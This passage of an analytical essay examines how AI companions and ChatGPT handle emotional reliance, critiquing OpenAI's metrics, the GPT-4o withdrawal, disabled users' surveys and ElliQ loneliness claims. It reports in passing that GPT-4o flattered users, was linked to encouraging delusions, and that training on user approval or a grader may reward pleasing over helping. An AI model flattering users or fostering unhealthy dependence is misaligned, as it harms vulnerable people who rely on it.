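| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 97% compliant, up from 50% for the August version |
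| Clinicians' ratings of 507 responses | 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |

The first two rows are broader than the definition because they include signs of "potentially heightened" attachment to ChatGPT, whether or not the attachment harms the user.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the automated test. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) A language model grades each answer, which passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence disallows. The test therefore only catches answers that err by encouraging dependence. It should fail an answer that encourages a user to give up their friends, but it would probably pass one that needlessly urges a housebound user to get out and meet people.

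OpenAI also built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means the older model's 50% understates its everyday performance, and any new version would probably have shown some of the improvement.

The clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the automated grader measured. In the addendum's more exact figures, the share of answers that failed the automated grading fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of 95%, while clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers. One would expect the clinicians' figure to be larger, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse on reliance than the August version of GPT-5. The conversations may have been different, or the clinicians may have had stricter standards. Training may also have fitted the model more closely to the grader's criteria than to the clinicians',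 which would be an ordinary case of Goodhart's law. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Clinicians also disagreed with each other. Across emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health conversations, they reached the same verdict on an answer 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. It gives no separate figure for emotional reliance. How good this is depends on how often clinicians approved of an answer. If each approved of half the answers, two clinicians judging at random would agree 50% of the time, and 71% would be clearly better. If each approved of 80%, chance alone would produce agreement of

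0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

and 71% would be barely better than guessing.

Some of this disagreement may arise because clinicians picture different users. A psychiatrist who imagines that a lonely student wrote the message could reasonably rate the same reply differently from one who imagines an 85-year-old widower. If so, a majority verdict would favor the kind of user most clinicians had in mind.

### The model answer

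OpenAI published one example of how it wants ChatGPT to handle emotional reliance. In it, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. In a warm reply, the model thanks the user and says it is there to add to "the good things people give you", not to replace them. It says real people can offer things such as surprise, challenge and care that goes beyond words on a screen. It adds that the user can come back at any time but deserves connection with others too. It ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier or better than talking to people.

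This is a good answer for a student who has started skipping dinner with friends to talk to the chatbot. It doesn't scold the student or end the conversation, and it may prompt some useful thought.

But the reply assumes that people are giving this user good things, and that the user could have more human contact by choosing it. Neither is true of everyone. Someone whose speech is hard to understand may prefer ChatGPT because strangers talk over them, and someone who has outlived their friends may have nobody to compare it with. Hearing that they deserve connection with others might remind them of what they lack without helping them get it. The reply also suggests that time with the chatbot may displace time with people, before the user has said what they would otherwise be doing.

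This fits poorly with OpenAI's advice for conversations about mental health. In the October 2025 Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks the model not to pretend to know what a user is going through, and to help people feel heard instead of focusing on fixing the problem. A preference for talking to AI is not necessarily a mental health matter, but the same caution seems to apply.

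The closing question is the best part of the reply for an atypical user, because the answer could show whether the chatbot is displacing human contact or making up for a lack of it. A user who says "You never disagree with me" needs a different response from one who says "I can't leave the house." But the question comes after the advice, and the example ends before the user answers. The question is also about what makes the chatbot appealing, so a user could answer truthfully ("you're patient") without revealing whether they have anyone else to talk to.

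The user's message begins with "That's why", so it follows something OpenAI left out, perhaps a reason the user had already given. If they had just described being ignored at a day center, for instance, the closing question would ask them to repeat themselves.

### Most flagged users could be false cases

A careful answer can still reach the wrong people. Suppose OpenAI checks a million weekly users with an automated detector for emotional reliance, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, really are too reliant. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of everyone else alone (its specificity). The detector's two rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a judgment this subtle.

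| | True cases | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

The detector flags 11,335 people, of whom 1,350 are true cases:

1,350 / 11,335 ≈ 12%

The other 88% are false positives. They outnumber the true cases because 1% of a very large group is more people than 90% of a very small one.

The result depends heavily on specificity. At 99.9% specificity, about 57% of flagged users would be true cases. OpenAI's detector could be that good or better. For example, if the published 0.15% is the share of users it flags, its false positives can't exceed 0.15% of all users. But OpenAI doesn't report the detector's error rates.

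OpenAI concedes in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this with testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI uses the footnote to explain why prevalence estimates are uncertain and doesn't discuss there what happens to people the system flags by mistake.

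OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. It has not said that emotional reliance alone triggers this. Even without a separate detector, ChatGPT has to judge from the conversation whether someone is too attached, and the same arithmetic applies to its errors. A false positive here is an unnecessary reminder about the value of other people. One reminder does little harm, but a daily user might get one every week.

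False positives are also likely to fall more often on people who use ChatGPT heavily, because they give a detector more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one message in 10,000, someone who sends 20 messages a week has a 0.2% chance of a false flag that week, while someone who sends 1,000 has a chance of nearly 10% (assuming the errors are independent). Heavy users who benefit from ChatGPT may also write the same things as people in trouble, such as saying goodnight to it, thanking it for being there and mentioning that they haven't spoken to anyone else all day.

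Suppose that 1% of the million users are heavy companion users who benefit from the chatbot, and that the detector wrongly flags 30% of them. They would account for 3,000 of the 9,985 false positives, although the detector's overall specificity would still be 99%. The detector would flag more than two of these users for each true case it caught. Nobody has measured how large this group is. Some people who seem to belong to it may also be slowly losing touch with others, as the evidence on isolated users suggests, so some flags that look false now could turn out to be correct.

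### What the Model Spec asks for

In October 2025, OpenAI also added a section to the Model Spec on respecting users' real-world ties, which tells models to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The rule is root-level, so neither developers nor users can switch it off. That is reasonable because someone who is dropping their friends for a chatbot might well switch it off, but it also prevents an isolated person from opting out. How much this matters depends on how the model applies the rule, since it could avoid encouraging isolation without bringing up other people in every affectionate conversation.

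A year later, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new part of the document covers how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what someone wants.

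This should help atypical users. If ChatGPT has a stored memory that a user is housebound and sees a nurse on Tuesdays, it could ask how Tuesday went instead of giving general advice to spend time with people. The new edition also warns against models privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because this risks paternalism. A model can raise something the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. So if someone says they prefer talking to AI, ChatGPT may bring up human contact but shouldn't assume they would choose more of it after some thought.

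In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A contented user with no human company is a difficult case, because respect for their choice and concern about their isolation call for different replies.

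OpenAI has said that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America. ChatGPT can carry safety-related context from one chat to the next, but OpenAI limits this feature to self-harm and harm to others. This context seems at least as necessary for detecting emotional reliance, since a single chat rarely shows whether someone has been seeing less of their friends over several months.

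### Results for different groups of users

By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added emotional reliance to the baseline safety checks it runs before launching a model. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 scored higher than its predecessors.

OpenAI does adjust the target for users under 18. In August 2025, it wrote that it had at first specified a single ideal behavior for all users and had later begun to add protections for minors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, but the limits on emotional reliance are stricter for users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. With them, the model should also avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real-world relationships, and should encourage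 teenagers who seem to need support to talk to parents, teachers or other trusted people. OpenAI tests these stricter limits separately, and Astra scored better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two October 2025 publications don't break down the emotional reliance scores by any user characteristic. The Astra card has separate results for under-18s, but its safety chapter has none for older, disabled or isolated adults. Under-18s are also the only group with their own section among the safety and health tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October.

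A high overall score could hide a serious problem in a small group. A failure rate of 2.4% would mean 24 failures in 1,000 test conversations. If 50 of those conversations involved isolated users, all 24 failures could be among them. The model could then fail in almost half of the conversations with isolated users and still score over 97% overall.

Breaking down the current score would only partly solve this, because the score was designed to detect answers that encourage dependence. OpenAI would also need to count answers that push people towards company they don't have. It already measures something similar, and reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgmental caveats. An unwanted lecture about friendship might count as such a caveat, but the result covers legitimate requests in general, not emotional reliance specifically.

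OpenAI may have good reasons not to sort its real users by disability or loneliness, since it would have to ask them about private matters or guess. It could instead use simulated users, as it already does in the mental health tests in its recent system cards. OpenAI could run the same conversation twice, once with a simulated user who has family nearby and once with one who has nobody, and ask clinicians whether each reply suits that user.

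## Disabled users and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model that it considered worse than GPT-5 on emotional reliance, many users reported what they had lost, which simulated users can't do. They included disabled people who said the model had helped them cope with daily life.

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In late September, the company confirmed that it could switch sensitive conversations to other models partway through a chat. It announced GPT-4o's final retirement on January 29, 2026, and removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13.

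OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said newer models had improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would let OpenAI concentrate on the models most people use.

GPT-4o also flattered people, a separate concern that the announcement doesn't mention. OpenAI had rolled back an especially flattering update in April 2025, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticizes the company for giving more weight to measures of user satisfaction. According to a Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm hard to contain.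 By then, OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breaks or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

So the withdrawal was only partly a wellbeing measure, and it didn't limit use, since subscribers could still talk to newer models. It therefore can't show whether a target for reducing use would harm disabled people, but it shows how easily a company can overlook a loss that affects very few users.

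### What the 0.1% figure leaves out

Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates about 100,000, and the Journal's report suggests it could be hundreds of thousands. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) objects that the 0.1% is a share of some 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and couldn't select GPT-4o. This is a fair point. If one user in twenty paid (an invented share), the same people would make up 2% of those who could select it. Subscribers also had to pick the model from a submenu for every new chat, so those who still used it presumably cared about it.

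A share of users also leaves out the size of each loss. In the accessibility survey described below, disabled users reported losing 4.1 points on a ten-point scale after August 2025. Even if everyone in the 0.1% lost that much, the average across all users would fall by only

0.001 × 4.1 = 0.0041 points

A gain of about 0.004 points for everyone else, too small for anyone to notice, would cancel out the loss. A company that tracked average wellbeing instead of usage would therefore have missed the loss too.

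The figure also doesn't show who these users were. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer who spoke to the Journal, credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt, helping him manage chronic pain and inspiring him to repair his relationship with his parents. The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has compiled involve the same model. The remaining users probably included some people GPT-4o helped a great deal and others it was harming.

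The 0.1% figure is more useful for deciding whether an old model is worth the cost of running it. OpenAI can't maintain every model forever, and a small user base is a reasonable argument for retiring one, but it doesn't show that retiring it will do little harm.

### What disabled users reported

For *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, Duchesne and Xu (2025) posted a questionnaire in December 2025 under the #keep4o hashtag and in a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. After removing invalid answers, they had 645 responses, although the #keep4o movement's press release gives the number as 604. Both researchers disclose that they belong to the movement and use GPT-4o as an accessibility aid.

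Respondents rated their functioning and wellbeing on a single scale from 1 to 10, before they used GPT-4o and while they had stable access to it. Among 418 current users, those with a disability or health condition reported improving by an average of 4.14 points, compared with 3.10 for the others. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's d), close to what researchers usually call a medium effect.

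Of the disabled users, 65% called GPT-4o a significant or essential accessibility aid. Much of the help was with thinking and communicating. Among 78 autistic users, 87% said they could communicate naturally without "translating", and 54% valued predictable interactions that took less mental effort. Some people with ADHD used it to plan and stay on task, and some with PTSD used it to manage their condition. About one in ten of the 62 people who used voice had motor or visual limitations that made text difficult.

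In a follow-up survey of 110 people who used GPT-4o as an aid, 75% said their human connections had improved while they had stable access, and one person said theirs had worsened. Most of those who reported an improvement said they had become better at explaining their thoughts and feelings to others. If that is accurate, comparing an hour with the chatbot to what the person would otherwise have done in that hour misses part of the benefit. For example, someone who uses the hour to work out how to tell their sister about their illness may see more of her the following week.

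Duchesne and Xu argue that measures against emotional reliance can't distinguish unhealthy dependence from reliance on an aid that works. In their survey, 55% of current users with a condition said that ChatGPT's model switching had deprived them of necessary support at a critical moment, compared with 35% of those without one.

### Why the survey can't give an average benefit

The researchers mainly reached people who were already upset about losing GPT-4o, so the survey can't show how much the model helped disabled people on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 disabled people tried it. For 100 of them, life improved by 5 points, and for the other 900 nothing changed, so the true average is 0.5. If 50 people from the first group and 10 from the second answer the survey, the average among respondents is

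50 × 5 / 60 ≈ 4.2 points

People whom GPT-4o harmed would probably be even less likely to respond.

This problem could also affect the gap between disabled and other respondents. The researchers sometimes advertised the questionnaire as an "accessibility impacts survey", which would especially attract disabled people who had found the model useful. It would not attract nondisabled people who had benefited a lot in the same way. This difference in recruitment alone could produce a one-point gap.

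Respondents also had to remember how they felt before they started using GPT-4o, which could be more than a year earlier. Current users with a condition reported losing 4.1 points since August 7, their entire gain, even though they still had access to GPT-4o when they answered. The model switching may have done that much damage, but people campaigning to save a model may also remember life with it as better, and life before it as worse, than they would have said at the time.

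Duchesne and Xu mistakenly compare the size of the effect with that of antidepressants. Their figure, an R² of 8.4%, describes how closely people's reported improvement tracked their reported reliance on GPT-4o. An antidepressant trial compares people who take the drug with people who take a placebo, and the survey has no equivalent of a placebo group.

The survey provides little evidence about heavy use. After the researchers accounted for how much people relied on the model, longer daily use was associated with slightly larger improvements, but the estimate was not statistically significant.

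A broader survey suggests that these respondents are unusual even among disabled people who use AI. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled American AI users for the American Foundation for the Blind. Only about 8% of all participants had used AI for psychotherapy or mental health support. These users liked its constant availability and anonymity, but some worried about canned answers and about harm to people with more complex conditions. Practical uses were much more common. For instance, 44% of disabled participants used AI to describe images or their surroundings, compared with 26% of nondisabled participants.

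### The protest posts

Two studies looked at what people posted under the hashtag. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Posts that referred to a loss of choice were more likely to mention users' rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI had removed the model, and people might have felt it even if GPT-5 had suited them.

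Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and had a language model classify them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. The classifications are still provisional. Wu has so far checked only how the reasons were classified, using 200 posts and one human coder.

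Neither study can estimate how many disabled people lost something important. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, which posted an average of about ten times each. Wu also places accessibility in a broad category called "public value and social ethics", along with equality and human–AI relationships. That category could therefore include both a blind user's complaint about losing an aid and a general argument about ethics.

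### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Many protesters said that OpenAI's newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about topics such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

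| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the differences in the other two measures were. In a conversation with a child who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Better crisis detection is a good reason to prefer the newer model for users in danger, however warm GPT-4o felt.

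But the test doesn't show that disabled users were wrong about what they had lost. It used GPT-5-mini, one of the smaller models of its generation, while OpenAI was moving GPT-4o's users to GPT-5.2. The researchers also instructed every model to be warm, which may have hidden differences that users noticed in ChatGPT. Most importantly, a ten-message script can't measure whether a model behaves as someone has come to expect after a year of daily use. Even if two models were equally empathetic, an autistic user could find one much more tiring because they had to learn its habits from scratch.

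### Comparing 30 disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what happens when companies change or remove companion chatbots. It covers 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new restrictions and model changes. For the 19 events with enough Reddit data, it estimates effects using about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it.

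Software classified each post for signs of loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts, and the researchers calculated the share of flagged posts each day. Put simply, their model for each event was

outcome on day t = baseline + trend × t + controls + θ + ψ × (days since the event)

The last two terms apply only from the day of the event. θ is the immediate jump, and ψ is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The controls came from forums about films, mental health and Alexa, so that bad news that upset all of Reddit, for example, wouldn't count as an effect of the disruption.

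On average, the odds of a post showing anxiety rose by 10.1%, suicidal expression by 11.5% and stress by 5.8%. If 2% of posts had shown suicidal expression before an event, for example, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The estimate for suicidal expression is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a decrease of about 1% to an increase of 25%.

The immediate response was worse when users lost, or could barely use, something they relied on to keep up the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic role-play. It was also worse when they lacked practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. The table gives the extra increase in odds associated with each.

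| Sign of distress | Relationship feature lost or restricted | No practical help |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal expression | +46% | no clear difference |
| Loneliness | +35% | +49% |
| Stress | +12% | no clear difference |
| Depression | +10% | +8% |

These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 19 events. The 49% could be anywhere from 7% to 108%. The extra loneliness after events without practical help faded by about 3.8% a day, which would eliminate it in about ten days. People may have recovered, or the loneliest users may have stopped posting once the chatbot was gone. Poor communication made no clear difference at first, but signs of depression then rose by an extra 1.4% a day.

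These results support giving practical help to people who lose a companion, whether through a model retirement or one of the service closures in China. They don't show that these people were better off with the chatbot than if they had never used it, since losing something can hurt whether or not it was good for you. The researchers mostly included events that had caused documented complaints, which probably makes disruptions look more harmful than they usually are.

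Do and colleagues found no clear evidence that disruptions were worse for vulnerable groups, but we can learn little from this about disabled ChatGPT users. They counted a group as vulnerable only if the change directly targeted it or the product served it, as with Moxie, a robot for children. Under that rule, the removal of GPT-4o counted as affecting general users, and any especially bad effect on disabled people would be averaged into the results for the whole forum.

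### How far to trust a user who says heavy use helps

None of these studies can measure the effect on an individual, so judging it depends largely on how seriously to take disabled users' own accounts. For example, a man with a physical disability might talk to a chatbot for four hours a day and say it makes his life better. His friends might meet in a pub with no step-free entrance, and he might have been waiting a year for a support worker.

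One reason for doubt is that people adapt their preferences to poor options. Philosophers such as Jon Elster and Martha Nussbaum call these adaptive preferences. The man may have stopped wanting to go to the pub because he can't get in. If so, his contentment doesn't show that he has as much company as he would want given a real choice.

This is a good argument for a ramp and a support worker, but a weak case for limiting his chatbot use. If his other options are bad, taking away four hours of conversation leaves him with only those. The chatbot can still be helping him now even if he has adapted to those options, though adaptation is a reason to ask him again once he can get into the pub.

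The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes takes a different view of such testimony in *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that physical disability is a way of being different that does not in itself make someone worse off, and that outsiders too readily dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good. A critic who calls their satisfaction adaptive must already assume that a disabled life is worse, which is the point in dispute. A designer who thinks that four hours a day with a chatbot must be miserable could be making a similar mistake. They may be imagining how they would feel if they suddenly lost their own social life, which is a poor guide to how the man feels about his.

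Barnes's argument supports believing the man about how his life is going, but it gives less support to a claim about why. Someone who started using GPT-4o, changed medication and moved to a better flat in the same year may know that they feel better without knowing which of these helped. Barnes also limits the argument to physical disability, while the accessibility survey included many people with autism, ADHD or mental health conditions. The argument might extend to some of them, but that needs a separate defense.

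The survey respondents also made a different kind of claim from the one Barnes defends. They said that their lives had been much worse without a particular product. The scale stops at 10, so an average gain of 4.14 means that disabled respondents rated their lives before GPT-4o at 5.86 or lower on average. A company could test their claim by following new users from before they start using the product.

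GPT-4o raises a further problem that has little to do with disability. According to the Journal, OpenAI trained updates to the model on users' choices between pairs of answers. This training may make a model better at winning approval without making it better for people, in which case their approval is weaker evidence that it helps them. Someone whose delusion the chatbot encourages may also sincerely say that it is the only one who understands them. These are reasons to be careful with praise from any user, and it would be unfair to apply that caution only to disabled users.

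A company should therefore start by believing the man, then look at signs of wellbeing that don't depend on how much he likes the chatbot. It could ask whether he still sees the people he used to see, sleeps properly and keeps his medical appointments, and ask again a few months later. If he does, there is little reason to push him to cut down, even if four hours a day looks sad to someone else. If he has stopped answering his friends' messages, the company has a reason to raise it with him, whether or not he is disabled.

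## Older people living alone and the ElliQ companion

Some programs give people a companion in the hope that they will use it often. The New York State Office for the Aging has been giving older people ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, since 2022. ElliQ has a touchscreen and a lamp-like head that lights up and swivels towards the user. It uses a camera and a microphone to detect when someone is nearby, then starts a conversation. It might ask what they had for dinner, suggest a memory game or remind them to take their pills. It can also place video calls.

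The agency announced in 2022 that it would give away more than 800 devices. Fortune (2023) reported that just over 300 people had received one, and the total reached 900 by January 2024. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) conclude in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* that the robot best suits older people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active.

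Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow and self-described shut-in, fits that description. She had been married for 65 years. In The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024), reprinted from the New York Times, she says she might have "lost her mind" without ElliQ. When she fell at home, the robot detected her call for help and phoned her neighbor, then her daughter.

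### What the 95% figure measures

In August 2023, the agency and the company announced their results under the headline *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023). Journalists still repeat the number. Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, credits ElliQ with reducing loneliness by 95%.

The agency's slides support a much weaker claim. According to a slide attached to *Testimony of Greg Olsen* (2024), the agency director's statement to state legislators, 95% of clients report that ElliQ is *helpful* in reducing loneliness and improving wellbeing. That percentage doesn't measure how much less lonely anyone became. For example, if 100 people averaged 6.5 on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9 and 95 of them dropped by one point, the average would fall by 0.95 points, or about 15%.

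The percentages on the slide form two sets of four answers, presumably one for loneliness and one for wellbeing. In both sets, the 95% is the sum of the two most common answers:

59.12 + 36.50 = 95.62

75.55 + 19.71 = 95.26

So on one question, more than a third of clients probably chose the weaker of two favorable answers. The slide gives no sample size, but all eight percentages correspond to whole numbers of people if 274 answered. Broadbent and colleagues report a New York sample of 107, so the slide may include later users or repeated surveys.

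The same paper reports a larger survey across several American and Canadian programs. Of 173 users, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), the company's own account of the survey, gives 95.9%, probably because it counted people who agreed only somewhat. In the paper, the share reporting a better quality of life rises from 74% to 90% when it includes those who answered "somewhat better".

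Both figures depend on users' own judgment of how they had changed, and the way the company collected the answers probably made them more favorable. ElliQ itself presented the seven questions, after at least 30 days in the home. Many users in earlier tests considered ElliQ a friend, so users may have found it awkward to tell it that it hadn't helped.

Of the 278 users the company approached, 105 didn't answer, and those who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. If none of the 105 felt less lonely, the share of users who did would be about 138 of 278, or 50%. If all of them felt less lonely, it would be 87%. The 278 also exclude anyone who stopped using ElliQ within the first month, and the paper doesn't report how many people did.

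The study also had no control group. Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes none. In the same article, Broadbent says that the company mainly ran the study and that the next step would be a randomized trial. A control group matters because New York's caseworkers ask applicants about loneliness before giving them a robot. Many people probably join at a low point, such as the months after a death, and some of them would feel better half a year later even without ElliQ.

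### How a target of less use would score the program

LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit aging services, reports that people in the New York pilot interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week, for 23 minutes a day. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors, but ElliQ isn’t one-size-fits-all* (2023) reports an average of 37 interactions a day, over half of them purely for companionship.

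This isn't especially heavy use when measured in minutes. The heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial averaged more. A typical ElliQ user's interactions last about 45 seconds, so a break reminder tied to long sessions would rarely appear. But if dependence were measured by the number of conversations, the same person would probably rank among the most dependent chatbot users.

The program would fail a target of less use by either count. People don't use ElliQ before it arrives, so the program would score best if nobody ever turned on any of the 900 robots. If half of the users unplugged theirs, average use would fall from 23 minutes to 11.5, and the score would improve regardless of how those people felt.

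Intuition Robotics assumes the reverse. Broadbent and colleagues write that "trust" between user and robot can be classified by the frequency, variety, consistency and depth of their interactions, so a user who talks to ElliQ more often appears to have a better relationship with it. That assumption can also be wrong. WAMC interviewed Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and has trouble getting out of her apartment complex in Elmira. She liked the complex's bingo night, but she preferred ElliQ to the other players, and one Thursday she stayed in to talk to it. The robot displaced human contact, yet a measure that treats more use as better would score the evening as a success.

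Another user, Rosemary Uzzo, found a Facebook group of ElliQ owners through the robot and hoped to organize gatherings with them. Uzzo and Lipham could easily spend the same amount of time with ElliQ each day. In the larger survey, 56% of respondents agreed that the robot helped them connect with other people. The other 44% didn't necessarily lose any contact, but the survey had no question about whether respondents had started skipping social activities such as bingo.

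Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness in older adults, told WAMC that lonelier people tend to want to talk to others less. A robot could therefore harm the social lives of extremely lonely people, even though they seem to be the obvious candidates for one. The New York figures don't rule out the earlier objection that chatbots hurt isolated people most.

A target of less use would suit some users, for whom a quieter robot would be an improvement. ElliQ prompts users several times a day, and Broadbent and colleagues report that this surprised or annoyed some of them. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such behavior intrusive or patronizing.

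### What phone calls from strangers achieved

A regular phone call is one alternative to a companion robot. In *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021) tested such calls in the summer of 2020 with 240 clients of a Meals on Wheels charity in Texas. The clients were 69 years old on average, and more than half lived alone.

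The researchers randomly assigned half of the clients to receive calls for four weeks. The callers were 16 people aged 17 to 23 with about two hours of training. Their main instruction was to ask about whatever the client brought up. They called every weekday for the first week, after which clients chose to receive between two and five calls a week. Most kept five. The calls were meant to last under ten minutes, though some ran longer. The other half of the clients received no calls until the final assessment.

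| Average score (higher is worse) | Calls, before | Calls, after | No calls, before | No calls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, UCLA scale (3–9) | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Loneliness, De Jong scale (0–6) | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Depression | 6.3 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Anxiety | 5.9 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 6.0 |

The calls reduced loneliness on the UCLA scale by about half a standard deviation relative to no calls, but the change on the De Jong scale was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Kahlon and colleagues suggest that the UCLA scale captures more of how people feel and the De Jong scale more of how they think about their relationships. Depression and anxiety also improved. However, 13 people in the call group missed the final assessment, compared with one in the other group, and the trial doesn't show whether the benefits lasted beyond four weeks.

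The calls did not significantly change participants' scores on a questionnaire about their networks of family and friends, but participants were less lonely, depressed and anxious. The program would have looked useless if it had been judged only by whether people gained friends or saw more of their relatives.

Other telephone programs have had mixed results. *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program*, a randomized trial in Spain, found that calls from nursing students reduced loneliness among older people. *Telephone-based group mental health support for older adults in central Canada*, a pilot of group sessions by phone, found no significant change in loneliness, and most participants were dissatisfied with the connection between group members. Human contact doesn't always help, and a group call with strangers may be a poor substitute for a call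 from someone who asks how you are.

### Why human contact is the wrong comparison for a limit

In the texting experiment discussed earlier, students' loneliness fell more with a human peer than with a companion chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, the students may have been comparing a peer who was getting to know them with a chatbot that started over every day. The review also suggests that a human peer, unlike any chatbot, may offer a way into a wider social circle.

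It is tempting to conclude from these two experiments that lonely people should spend less time with chatbots. But they answer different questions from the one a usage limit raises. Let H be a person's wellbeing with regular human contact, C their wellbeing with a chatbot instead, and N their wellbeing with neither. Then:

- the phone trial estimates H − N
- the texting experiment's comparison of peer and chatbot estimates H − C
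- a limit that removes the chatbot and supplies nobody changes wellbeing by N − C

Even if human contact is better than a chatbot, taking the chatbot away can either help or harm the user. Suppose human contact is worth 1.1 points more than nothing. If it is worth 0.5 points more than a chatbot, the chatbot is worth 0.6 points more than nothing, and taking it away leaves the user 0.6 points worse off. If human contact is worth 1.5 points more than a chatbot, the chatbot leaves the user 0.4 points worse off than nothing would, and taking it away helps.

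In principle, subtracting one result from the other would show which case is real:

(H − C) − (H − N) = N − C

But this only works if all three values describe the same kind of person and the same kind of human contact. The available experiments involve mostly older, homebound Texans who received phone calls and first-year students who sent texts. There is little reason to expect a chatbot to be worth the same to both groups.

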